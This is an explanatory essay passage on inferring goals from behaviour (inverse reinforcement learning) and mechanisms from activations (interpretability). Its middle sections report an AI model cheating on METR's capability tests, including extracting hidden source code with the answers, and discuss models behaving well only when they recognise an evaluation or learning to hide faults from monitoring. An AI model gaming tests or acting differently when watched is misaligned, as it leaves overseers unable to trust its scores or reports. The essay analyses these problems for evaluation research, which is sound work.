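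Sternberg recommends using brain signals in the same way as other measures, by varying two factors within one task and looking for regions where only one of them has an effect. *Modular processes in mind and brain* discusses such an experiment by Schumacher and D'Esposito, who studied how people perceive a stimulus and select a response. Some regions responded significantly to only one of the two factors. But in all five cases where a factor had no significant effect on a region, the signal changed in the same direction as in regions where that factor's effect was significant. If those five effects were zero and independent of one another, all five would match in direction only about 3 percent of the time. The regions may therefore be less specialised than the significance tests suggest.

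Even a brain region that responds to a single factor may not be necessary for the task, because its activity could be a side effect. Researchers can get better evidence by disrupting the region and seeing whether performance suffers. They can do this briefly in healthy people with *transcranial magnetic stimulation*, which uses a magnetic pulse to disrupt activity in part of the brain. This method also depends on the assumption that the pulse affects only the intended region and process, and Sternberg notes that scientists still disagree about how the pulses work. Researchers can intervene much more precisely inside an artificial neural network.

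## Goals and abilities from behaviour

People's actions depend on both what they want and how they choose. A woman who walks past a restaurant may dislike the food, or she may not have noticed that it was open. In the hearing test, the experimenter knew which bursts contained a tone, so he or she could tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who infers goals from behaviour can't identify mistakes this way, because an action is a mistake only if it works against what the person wanted, which is what the observer is trying to find out.

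### Inferring a reward from choices

In *reinforcement learning*, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a computer learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works out a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to supply reward functions for artificial agents.

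The calculation needs an assumption about how a person gets from a reward to an action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the behavioural model and describe three standard ones. The simplest assumes that people always take the best action. Another, *Boltzmann rationality*, assumes that they usually do:

P(action) ∝ e^(βQ),

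where *Q* is the total reward available after taking the action, and β measures how consistently the person picks better actions. The last assumes that people give up some reward to keep their choices varied.

Suppose a commuter takes the bus on 73 percent of mornings and walks on the others. The commuter then chooses the bus 2.7 times as often as walking, a ratio of about e¹. The commuter values the bus 1 unit more than walking if β is 1, but only half a unit more if β is 2.

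The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, but people often repeat the same ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. If the student did this every term, the model would imply that the student likes missing deadlines.

### Many pairs, one behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot avoid this problem by learning people's biases along with their goals, because behaviour alone is not enough to infer both.

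They begin by giving the observer every advantage. The observer knows the person's *policy*, π, which is a complete list of what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would add nothing. They then describe the person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. A pair fits the behaviour if

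p(R) = π.

This is one equation with two unknowns, like the first reading of the two lamps. Any reward function can satisfy it, because one possible planner returns π whatever the reward.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives losing at chess as an example of something that models of nearly perfect planners cannot explain. Suppose Clara captures her opponent's queen, and two moves later her opponent checkmates her. The obvious explanation is that she wanted to win but looked only one move ahead, judging each move by the pieces left on the board. The table gives this explanation and three others.

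| What Clara wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | Looks one move ahead and plays the move that seems best for her goal |
| To lose | Looks one move ahead and plays the move that seems worst for her goal |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Plays whichever move she wants most |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit that no goal affects |

Suppose capturing the queen gains 9 points, a quiet move gains nothing and a third move loses 3. If Clara wants to win, the moves score 9, 0 and −3, and she plays the one with the highest score. If she wants to lose, they score −9, 0 and 3, and her upside-down planner plays the one with the lowest score. She captures the queen in both cases, and the two explanations predict the same move in every other position too.

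More games would rule out some explanations. For example, if Clara wanted to lose and planned perfectly, she would avoid giving checkmate whenever she could, but she gives it whenever it is one move away. No number of games, however, can distinguish a Clara who wants to win from one who wants to lose but chooses moves as if she wanted to win. A champion's moves likewise fit both a perfect planner who wants to win and a perfectly bad planner who wants to lose. In general, if −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

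The difference matters to anyone who wants to help Clara, since one explanation calls for better advice and the other for worse advice. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about *regret*, the reward a person loses because the helper did not act in the best possible way. They show that whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives a regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

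### Why simplicity does not settle it

The upside-down planner seems absurd, and the natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward.

Adding two minus signs to a program for one pair turns it into a program for the negated pair. This works in both directions, so the two programs are almost the same length.

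The explanations in which Clara wants only to make the moves she makes, or wants nothing, are also short. Any program for a planner and reward that fit her behaviour can calculate her policy by running the planner on the reward. A few more instructions turn that policy into a reward of 1 for each move she makes and 0 for every other move, or into a fixed habit. If the shortest program for any such pair takes 10,000 bits and the extra instructions take 50, each of these two explanations takes at most 10,050 bits, so no other explanation that fits can be more than 50 bits shorter.

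Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the pair we would consider reasonable is much longer, because it has to specify which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to account for such details. People also disagree about what is rational and change their minds about their own choices, so judgements about rationality add information that the policy doesn't contain.

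This last step is a conjecture, supported by examples but not proved. It looks false for Clara, since "wants to win, looks one move ahead" is about as short as an explanation can be. The conjecture is more plausible for a whole human life.

The argument about the negated pair does not need the conjecture, but it has its own gap. Occam's razor is often applied by halving an explanation's probability for every extra bit. If the two minus signs took 10 bits, a Clara who wants to win would be about 1,000 times as probable as one who wants to lose. However, a programming language may have equally short commands for "highest" and "lowest", and "win" is no shorter than "lose". The preference would then vanish or even reverse, so it depends on the choice of language and is not evidence about Clara. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their results hold only for "reasonable" languages, and that nobody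 has settled what makes a language reasonable. In a sufficiently odd language, the program for the intended pair could be a single character.

### What would escape the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can infer goals. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree, so they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and argue that observation alone cannot supply them.

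A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's shorter version of the argument, thought such assumptions were easy to find. We could require that people get what they want much more often than they would by chance, and that the reward function be simple. The first requirement rules out the Clara who wants to lose and the one who wants nothing. The second rules out the Clara who wants to make exactly the moves she makes, because her reward function lists a move for every position.

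This is a good objection to the claim that *any* values are possible, but it does not identify the right ones. Clara's moves fit the goal of capturing pieces better than the goal of winning, and the two goals are equally simple. The commenter noticed this tendency to mistake a means for an end. Armstrong replied that he wants inverse reinforcement learning to work, but that nobody has stated the necessary assumptions in enough detail.

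Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, explains why these details cannot be left for later. A machine with a perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour can imitate the person, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, it must identify which actions were mistakes, so the model of error is "the main affair". Simple models of error are good enough for driving, but probably not for designing a city.

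Another way to tell goals and abilities apart is to look at how the person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want him to win and judge from his confident play that he will. Examining her decision procedure could show which explanation is right, provided that the observer knows what each part of it stands for.

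Finally, an observer who already knows the goal can measure planning ability instead. Chess players nearly always want to win, so their moves show how far ahead they plan. MIT News describes a model of limited planning whose results matched measures of the players' skill.

### What behaviour reveals when the planner is known

Even if the observer knows exactly how someone plans, some features of the reward remain hidden. Suppose the commuter's bus goes to the station, a short walk from the office. The bus ride takes 2 units of effort, the walk from the station takes 2, and walking all the way from home takes 5. The total rewards are −4 for taking the bus and −5 for walking, which gives the difference of 1 calculated earlier.

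Now suppose instead that the commuter loves getting to the station and hates leaving it. The bus is worth +3 and the walk from the station −7, so the total is still −4. This commuter takes the bus exactly as often as the other one. The general rule is

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next place) − Φ(current place),

where Φ, called a *potential*, gives any number to each place, and γ is the *discount factor*, which makes later rewards count for less. In the example γ is 1, and Φ is 5 at the station and 0 elsewhere. Whatever the commuter gains on arriving somewhere, he loses on leaving, so every route from home to the office keeps its total.

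*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that, when the planner and environment are known, behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general environments and adds that behaviour does not determine the rewards in situations that never arise.

Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity is harmless when the inferred reward is used in the environment where the behaviour took place. In a new environment, it may do harm. Suppose roadworks send the bus back to the commuter's home. The best plan under the original reward is now to walk, but if the other reward still gives +3 for taking the bus, the best plan under that reward is to ride in circles forever, collecting 3 units each time.

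Watching people in several environments therefore reduces the ambiguity, as Cao and colleagues showed in 2021. Seeing what the commuter does during the roadworks, for example, will rule out one of the two reward functions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof of when several environments are enough for the inferred reward to work in a new one, even if its exact values remain unknown. Each environment has a table of probabilities for where every action leads. The environments are enough if these tables are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

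New environments do not help in the same way when the planner is unknown. Clara's policy already covers every position, and her upside-down planner would also match her moves in any other game.

Goals are even harder to infer when people interact, because the best action in a game depends on what the other player does. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that the exact reward can be impossible to recover from one fixed pair of strategies. The paper therefore aims to find a reward that leads to nearly the same responses as the true one.

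### How errors in the planner distort the goal

No one has an exact model of how people plan, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models are robust to some errors but not others. Even a slightly wrong discount factor, or slightly wrong beliefs about where actions lead, can make the inferred reward very wrong.

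A small error in the assumed discount factor can greatly distort an estimate of how much someone values a delayed reward. Suppose a person is indifferent between 1 unit of reward now and a prize in 100 days. If the person's discount factor is 0.99 a day, the prize is worth 1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or 2.7 units. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.95 will calculate 1/0.95¹⁰⁰, or 169 units. The 4 percent error in the discount factor makes the prize seem 62 times as valuable as it is. More observations of the same choice would not reveal the error.

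Wrong assumptions about how an agent plans can also lead to wrong inferences about its goal. Alanqary and colleagues showed 18 people animations of a figure in a maze trying to reach one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors that needed single-use keys. In one animation, the figure used a key on the first door towards the red gem without collecting the other keys it needed, and got stuck at the second door. The viewers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened. The Boltzmann model shifted towards the yellow gem, because that was the only one the figure could still reach without a key. A model that assumed the figure planned only a few steps ahead favoured the red gem, as people did.

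Across all 16 animations, the limited planner's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the viewers' judgements. The researchers had tuned each model to those judgements, so the result is better evidence of how people interpret mistakes than of how people make them. But if Armstrong and Mindermann are right that people share normative assumptions, tuning models to people's judgements is a sensible way to find out what those assumptions are.

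*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) models agents whose behaviour comes from two decision systems. An observer who treated these agents as fully rational could get their goals wrong and, in trying to help, suggest changes that left them worse off.

It is also uncertain whether a reward function can represent human preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that it can, partly because people hold values that they cannot compare on a single scale. If it cannot, inverse reinforcement learning will still produce a reward function, but that function may not measure anything in the person.

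### How capable is a model that cheats?

The same problem arises in tests of AI models' abilities, because a score depends on both what the model can do and how it approaches the task. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, ran into this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR reports a model's *50% time horizon*. If the horizon is 10 hours, the model succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours.

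GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored the runs with cheating.

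| Cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

To see what each rule assumes, suppose a model attempts a long task 100 times. It solves the task honestly 30 times, fails honestly 20 times and cheats 50 times. How often could it have solved the task if it had never cheated?

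METR's standard rule counts the cheating runs as failures, which gives 30 percent. This is an accurate measure of ability only if the model would have failed every time it cheated. It may underestimate the model's ability, since a model can cheat on a problem it could have solved.

Counting them as successes gives 80 percent and assumes that the model would have solved the task every time. Finding an exploit is arguably also a skill, but a different one that would be useless for work with no hidden answer to find.

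Leaving out the runs where the model cheated gives 30 successes in 50 runs, or 60 percent. This estimate is right only if the model would have done equally well in the other runs without cheating. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, 60 percent is too high.

The true figure in this example is between 30 and 80 percent, and the runs cannot narrow that range. All three rules also assume that the testers caught every case of cheating, since any case the testers missed would count as an honest success.

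Excluding runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Such tasks were already scarce, as only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. This conclusion seems reasonable, but the trend is weak evidence about whether a particular model has departed from it. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Changing the wording while keeping the tasks the same, much as psychologists change the rewards in a hearing test, would better separate ability from willingness to follow the rules.

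### Good conduct in a test

Developers also test how a model behaves, for example whether it deceives its users. A model may behave well in such a test because of a stable disposition, or because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*.

Let *w* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, *g* its rate of misconduct in those runs, and *b* its rate when it believes that the situation is real. The testers observe

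misconduct in tests = wg + (1 − w)b.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of tests, and let *b* be the rate at which it misbehaves when it does not recognise a test. If it never recognises a test, *b* is 2 percent. If it recognises 80 percent of tests and always behaves well in those, *b* is 10 percent, and the model will misbehave five times as often in real use as it did in the tests. Running more tests of the same kind would measure the 2 percent more precisely but would not distinguish between these two cases.

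Researchers have therefore tried to measure *w* separately. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, uses two methods. One counts how often a model mentions, without prompting, that it may be in a test. The other asks the model to distinguish records of tests from records of real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) collects results of both kinds. The testing organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that such mentions rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. These figures are lower bounds on how often the models recognised a test, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it. Models that do not write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1 percent of the time, but they do not obviously behave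 as if they were unaware of them. A rise in mentions is also a combined effect, since the model may have become better at recognising tests or just more likely to comment on them.

Asking the model directly avoids that difficulty. On a benchmark of 1,000 records from 61 sources, the highest score among nine leading models was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on records of a model acting as an agent. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would give 0.5. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unasked, or may not act on that knowledge.

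Even if the testers knew *w*, they would still need to separate *g* from *b*. They could compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it does not. This assumes that a model that does not mention a test is unaware of it, and that the two sets of runs are otherwise alike. Doubts about these assumptions can stop an assessment altogether. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

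Testers can also make their scenarios more realistic, which should lower *w*. But the British institute points out that many of the tests concern high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test even if the details are convincing.

A more direct approach is to alter the model's internal activity so that it no longer treats the situation as a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues in which this made a model behave more as it does in real use. The method assumes that the change affects only the model's recognition of tests. If it also weakens the model's disposition to behave well, the testers will overestimate *b*.

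Even a clear difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use would not show what caused it. The unusual style of test prompts might disrupt the model's responses, or the model might pursue different aims when it detects a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a problem of identifiability, and argues that behaviour within the tests is the same in both cases.

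METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard good conduct is to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured by the model's obvious faults, because OpenAI had detected and reported them, and METR expected it to notice more serious ones too. This record is fair evidence that OpenAI's monitoring catches open misconduct, but much weaker evidence that it would catch misconduct a model tried to hide. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It says evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out whether they had.

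## The mechanisms of neural networks from outputs and activations

Outside testers who see only a model's behaviour have trouble separating its goals from its abilities. The model's developers have far more data because they can also record everything that happens inside it.

An artificial *neural network* is a long calculation built from simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and passes on a number called its *activation*. The units between the input and the output are called "hidden units", but anyone with a copy of the network can read their activations exactly. A computer, not a person, sets the weights during training by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good enough.

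Weights and activations are therefore accessible, but the mechanism is not. The mechanism consists of the steps from a question to an answer and the parts of the network that carry out each step. Research that tries to find it is called *mechanistic interpretability*.

### Different networks with the same outputs

One common kind of hidden unit passes on its sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. A small network with two such units might calculate

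y = 2 × max(0, 3x − 1) + 5 × max(0, x + 4).

Listing the second unit first does not change the network's output. Doubling the numbers inside the first unit and halving the 2 outside it, which gives 1 × max(0, 6x − 2), does not change it either. When *x* is 1, for example, both versions of this unit contribute 4. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains that a layer of *d* such units has *d*! possible orders (3,628,800 for ten units), and that each unit can be rescaled independently.

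These differences are as harmless as a change from kilometres to miles. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that when reordering and rescaling are the only changes that leave a network's outputs alone, researchers can often recover the weights from the outputs, apart from their order and scale. But some networks have other equivalents. Take these two:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

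y = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, −x − 1) − 1.

Both networks give *y* = *x* for every input. The units in the first network switch on or off when *x* is 0, and those in the second when *x* is −1, so reordering or rescaling the units cannot turn one network into the other. Someone with a complete record of the outputs could not tell which network produced them.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks trained on the same task can also appear to use different methods. The best-known example is modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks usually arranged the numbers around a circle.

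Earlier researchers had described one way to use the circle, the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles. For example, ten o'clock is at 300 degrees and three o'clock is at 90, which add up to 390. Subtracting a full turn leaves 30 degrees, which is one o'clock.

Zhong and colleagues described a second method, which they called the Pizza algorithm. It uses the midpoint between the two numbers, which is inside the circle. For 10 and 3, this point lies on the line through the centre that joins 12:30 to 6:30. So do the midpoints of 12 and 1, of 8 and 5, and of every other pair whose sum is 1, so the line gives the answer. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre. Pizza networks reduce such errors by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. One network got 33 percent of the sums right when the researchers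 left it with a single circle, and 91 percent when they left it with three.

Correct answers don't show which method a network uses. But the network gives every possible answer a score and picks the highest, and the scores are more informative. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the Pizza algorithm scores answer *c* as

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Clock algorithm has only the second factor, so on a 12-hour dial the correct answer always scores 0.13 higher than its neighbours. In the Pizza algorithm, this margin depends on the distance between the two numbers being added. It is 0.13 for 12 + 1 but only 0.03 for 10 + 3. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale where 0 means that the distance fully determines the correct answer's score. They classified a network with a value of 0.17 as Pizza and one with a value of 0.85 as Clock.

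A reasonable fit to one formula would have been weak evidence. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that formulas based on the Clock algorithm explain 81 percent of the variation in artificial Pizza scores, and that the reverse is also true. Fitting one set of formulas first and then measuring how much the other adds is more informative. Adding the Pizza formulas to the Clock ones explains another 19 percent of the variation in artificial Pizza scores, but never more than about another 0.1 percent for the paper's trained networks.

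Later researchers doubted that there were two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues took the networks that Zhong's team had published and examined the hidden units in groups instead of one at a time. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, the activations of a group formed a flat disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. They concluded that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both kinds of network as implementations of a single, more abstract algorithm, despite their low-level differences.

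The disc is good evidence that the two networks represent the numbers in similar ways. But their scores still differ, at 0.17 and 0.85, so whether they use "the same algorithm" depends partly on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. This dispute arose even though the networks have only 3,481 possible inputs and everyone involved could read every weight.

### A model's account of its own arithmetic

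Asking a language model how it reached an answer seems like a shortcut to learning its mechanism. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. The model correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, which is the method taught in schools.

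The researchers had traced the calculation inside the model and instead found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "about 36" with "about 60" to get "about 92". The other handled only the last digits, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers traced the prompt that led up to the model's explanation, they found the same paths.

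The model's account was partly right, since it did combine the 6 and the 9, but the tracing showed no sign that it carried the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. If so, its explanation is evidence of how people describe addition, but only weak evidence of how the model adds.

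However, the tracing was also an indirect measurement. The hidden units were too hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a *replacement model* to imitate part of the original using 30 million components that were easier to interpret. They then traced how these components affected one another. The replacement did not match the original exactly, and the difference between their activations had no interpretation. They report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to publish.

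They tested the last-digit path by altering the original model. The same component was active when the model completed a journal citation in which the volume number ended in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ended in 9. The model predicted 1995 as the publication year. When the researchers replaced the component with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the component adds last digits. This is strong evidence for that step, but it does not show that the two paths are the whole mechanism.

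Kantamneni and Tegmark give another account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, based on three other language models. They found that the models represent numbers along a helix, a curve like a coiled spring, and proposed that the models add them with the Clock algorithm. Both accounts could be right, since different models may add in different ways. But the two groups also looked for different things, Kantamneni and Tegmark for a geometrical shape and the other group for separate components.

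### Separating mixed activations

Lindsey and colleagues needed a replacement model because a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each one a pattern of activity across many units. Researchers call such a pattern a *feature*. An activation is then a combined effect, the sum of the features present.

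Suppose a network has two units and three possible features, with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). If an experimenter reads the activations as (1, 1), those two readings cannot determine the three unknown feature strengths. The activations could come from the first two features with a strength of 1 each, from the third alone with a strength of 1.41, or from all three at half those strengths.

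A *sparse autoencoder* chooses among these possibilities by assuming that only a few features are active at once. It is a second network, which rewrites the activations of the first as a list of feature strengths and then tries to rebuild the activations from the list. The original version learns the features by making

(rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

as small as possible over many examples, where λ sets how strongly it favours short lists. A newer version, called TopK, simply limits how many features can be active at a time.

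The assumption can lead to the wrong answer. Suppose the first unit represents red and the second represents triangles, so a red triangle produces (1, 1). The true description uses two features, with strengths that add up to 2. A single "red triangle" feature along the diagonal has a strength of only 1.41, so training will favor it. If plain red objects, plain triangles and red triangles are equally common, describing an object takes an average of 1.33 active features with the true list, but only 1 with a list that includes "red triangle".

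Both lists rebuild every activation perfectly, so the mistake leaves no residual, and more examples in the same proportions would not help. The network might really have a "red triangle" feature, in which case the autoencoder would be right, but the activations are the same either way.

Something similar seems to happen in practice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, cite a case of an autoencoder with one feature for words beginning with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature may then stay off for "lion", even though the word begins with L.

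Paulo and Belrose wanted to know whether autoencoders find the features that a model really uses. If they do, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same features. The researchers trained two autoencoders, with 32,768 features each, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. A computer then paired the features of one with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. A pair counted as shared if the two features' directions were within about 46 degrees of each other, both for reading the activations and for rebuilding them. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so two directions are unlikely to be that close by chance.

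Only 42 percent of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. The researchers also trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, and about 35 percent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

True features might still exist despite these results, in a list so long that each autoencoder finds a different part of it. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. But larger autoencoders agreed less, when they should agree more if each finds more of the same list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are "a pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses.

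Features were also more consistent with the original type of autoencoder, which penalises the sum of the strengths, than with TopK. Earlier researchers who used the original type on the model GPT-2, with fewer features, had found more than 90 percent agreement. More consistent features are not necessarily more accurate, however. In the red triangle example, every autoencoder with room for a third feature would tend to make the same mistake.

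More encouragingly, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that although individual features varied from one autoencoder to the next, the spaces that groups of features spanned were much the same. Similarly, geophysicists may know the average density of a thick layer but not the density at each depth. The paper also warns that automatic labelling can produce plausible descriptions even for random features, so a feature that makes sense to people may still be an accident of training.

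### How many explanations pass the tests?

Features are only the parts of a mechanism. Researchers also want to know the *circuit*, the set of units and connections that produces a particular behaviour, and the algorithm the circuit carries out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation would meet the field's own standards. They used networks small enough for a computer to check a huge number of candidates.

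Their first example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained on XOR, a task where the output should be 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network could calculate this in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and output 1 if either is true.

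One standard approach is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. Researchers using this approach deleted everything outside each possible circuit and ran what was left. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit as a simple logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that matched its activations. The circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 altogether.

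The other approach starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network, using a test called an *interchange intervention*. The experimenter runs the network on one input, copies some of its activations into a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. For example, if certain units are supposed to represent "at least one input is 1", copying their activations should have the same effect on the network's output as copying that value has on the algorithm's. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to parts of the network.

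These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection. The more important finding, that incompatible algorithms passed the same test, still holds. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because it left fewer spare units, but not to one.

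Choosing the smallest circuit did not settle the matter either. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation because it uses one more unit, and it is hard to see why they should. Training rewards correct outputs, and a network need not use the smallest possible circuit to produce them.

More than one of the 85 circuits may be genuine, because a network can contain backup routes that can each do the job alone. In that case, there is no single correct circuit to find. Backup routes cannot explain why one circuit has hundreds of interpretations, though, because those interpretations disagree about what the same units do.

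### Matching any network to any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues assigned each step of an algorithm to particular units, but in a large network, a step may be spread over many units in a complicated way. Researchers therefore often use a formula called an *alignment map* to translate the activations into new variables before they look for the algorithm. A computer adjusts the map until the network passes as many interchange interventions as possible.

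*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under five assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves it. The most important assumption is that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost. This seems to hold approximately for real networks.

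Roughly, the result holds because a complicated enough map can implement the algorithm itself, even if the network does not. If every input produces distinct activations, the map can identify the input from them, look up what the algorithm would do, and output activations that produce that answer.

In one experiment, the task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. One algorithm for this task identifies the giver and then names the other person. Using a complicated map, Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm perfectly to language models whose weights were still random. Those models could not do the task, so they were not using the algorithm.

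A *linear* map, which only rotates or reflects the space of activations, gave much more plausible results. In a model with 410 million weights, its success rose as the model learned the task and became nearly perfect only at the end of training. This fits the idea that a linear map finds structure that is really in the model. But the researchers say they cannot justify this intuition formally, and even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model on the task.

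### Can better tests single out one mechanism?

The most obvious response is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. This relies on the enabling assumption that the network represents concepts in a simple way. There is evidence that networks represent at least some concepts in more complicated ways, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only when there is reason to think the assumption holds for the features being studied.

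*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a linear map can find a false feature, by linking unrelated features so that together they imitate the one a researcher is looking for. With a somewhat more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper adds that finding a false feature does not rule out a real one, since the network may represent it in a form the map cannot detect.

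Another response is to test explanations by changing the network. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. Their tracing suggested that the model first identified the state as Texas. To test this, they suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California that they had found using a different question. The model then answered Sacramento, the capital of California.

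Interchange interventions also change the network, and Sutter's untrained models passed them. Sutter's team adjusted their map until the interventions worked, whereas Lindsey's team chose and labelled their features before measuring the interventions' effects. An explanation is much less likely to fail a test it has been adjusted to pass. A complicated map did fail when Sutter's team tested it on sentences with names it had never seen. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a simple way to detect a map that has memorised its answers.

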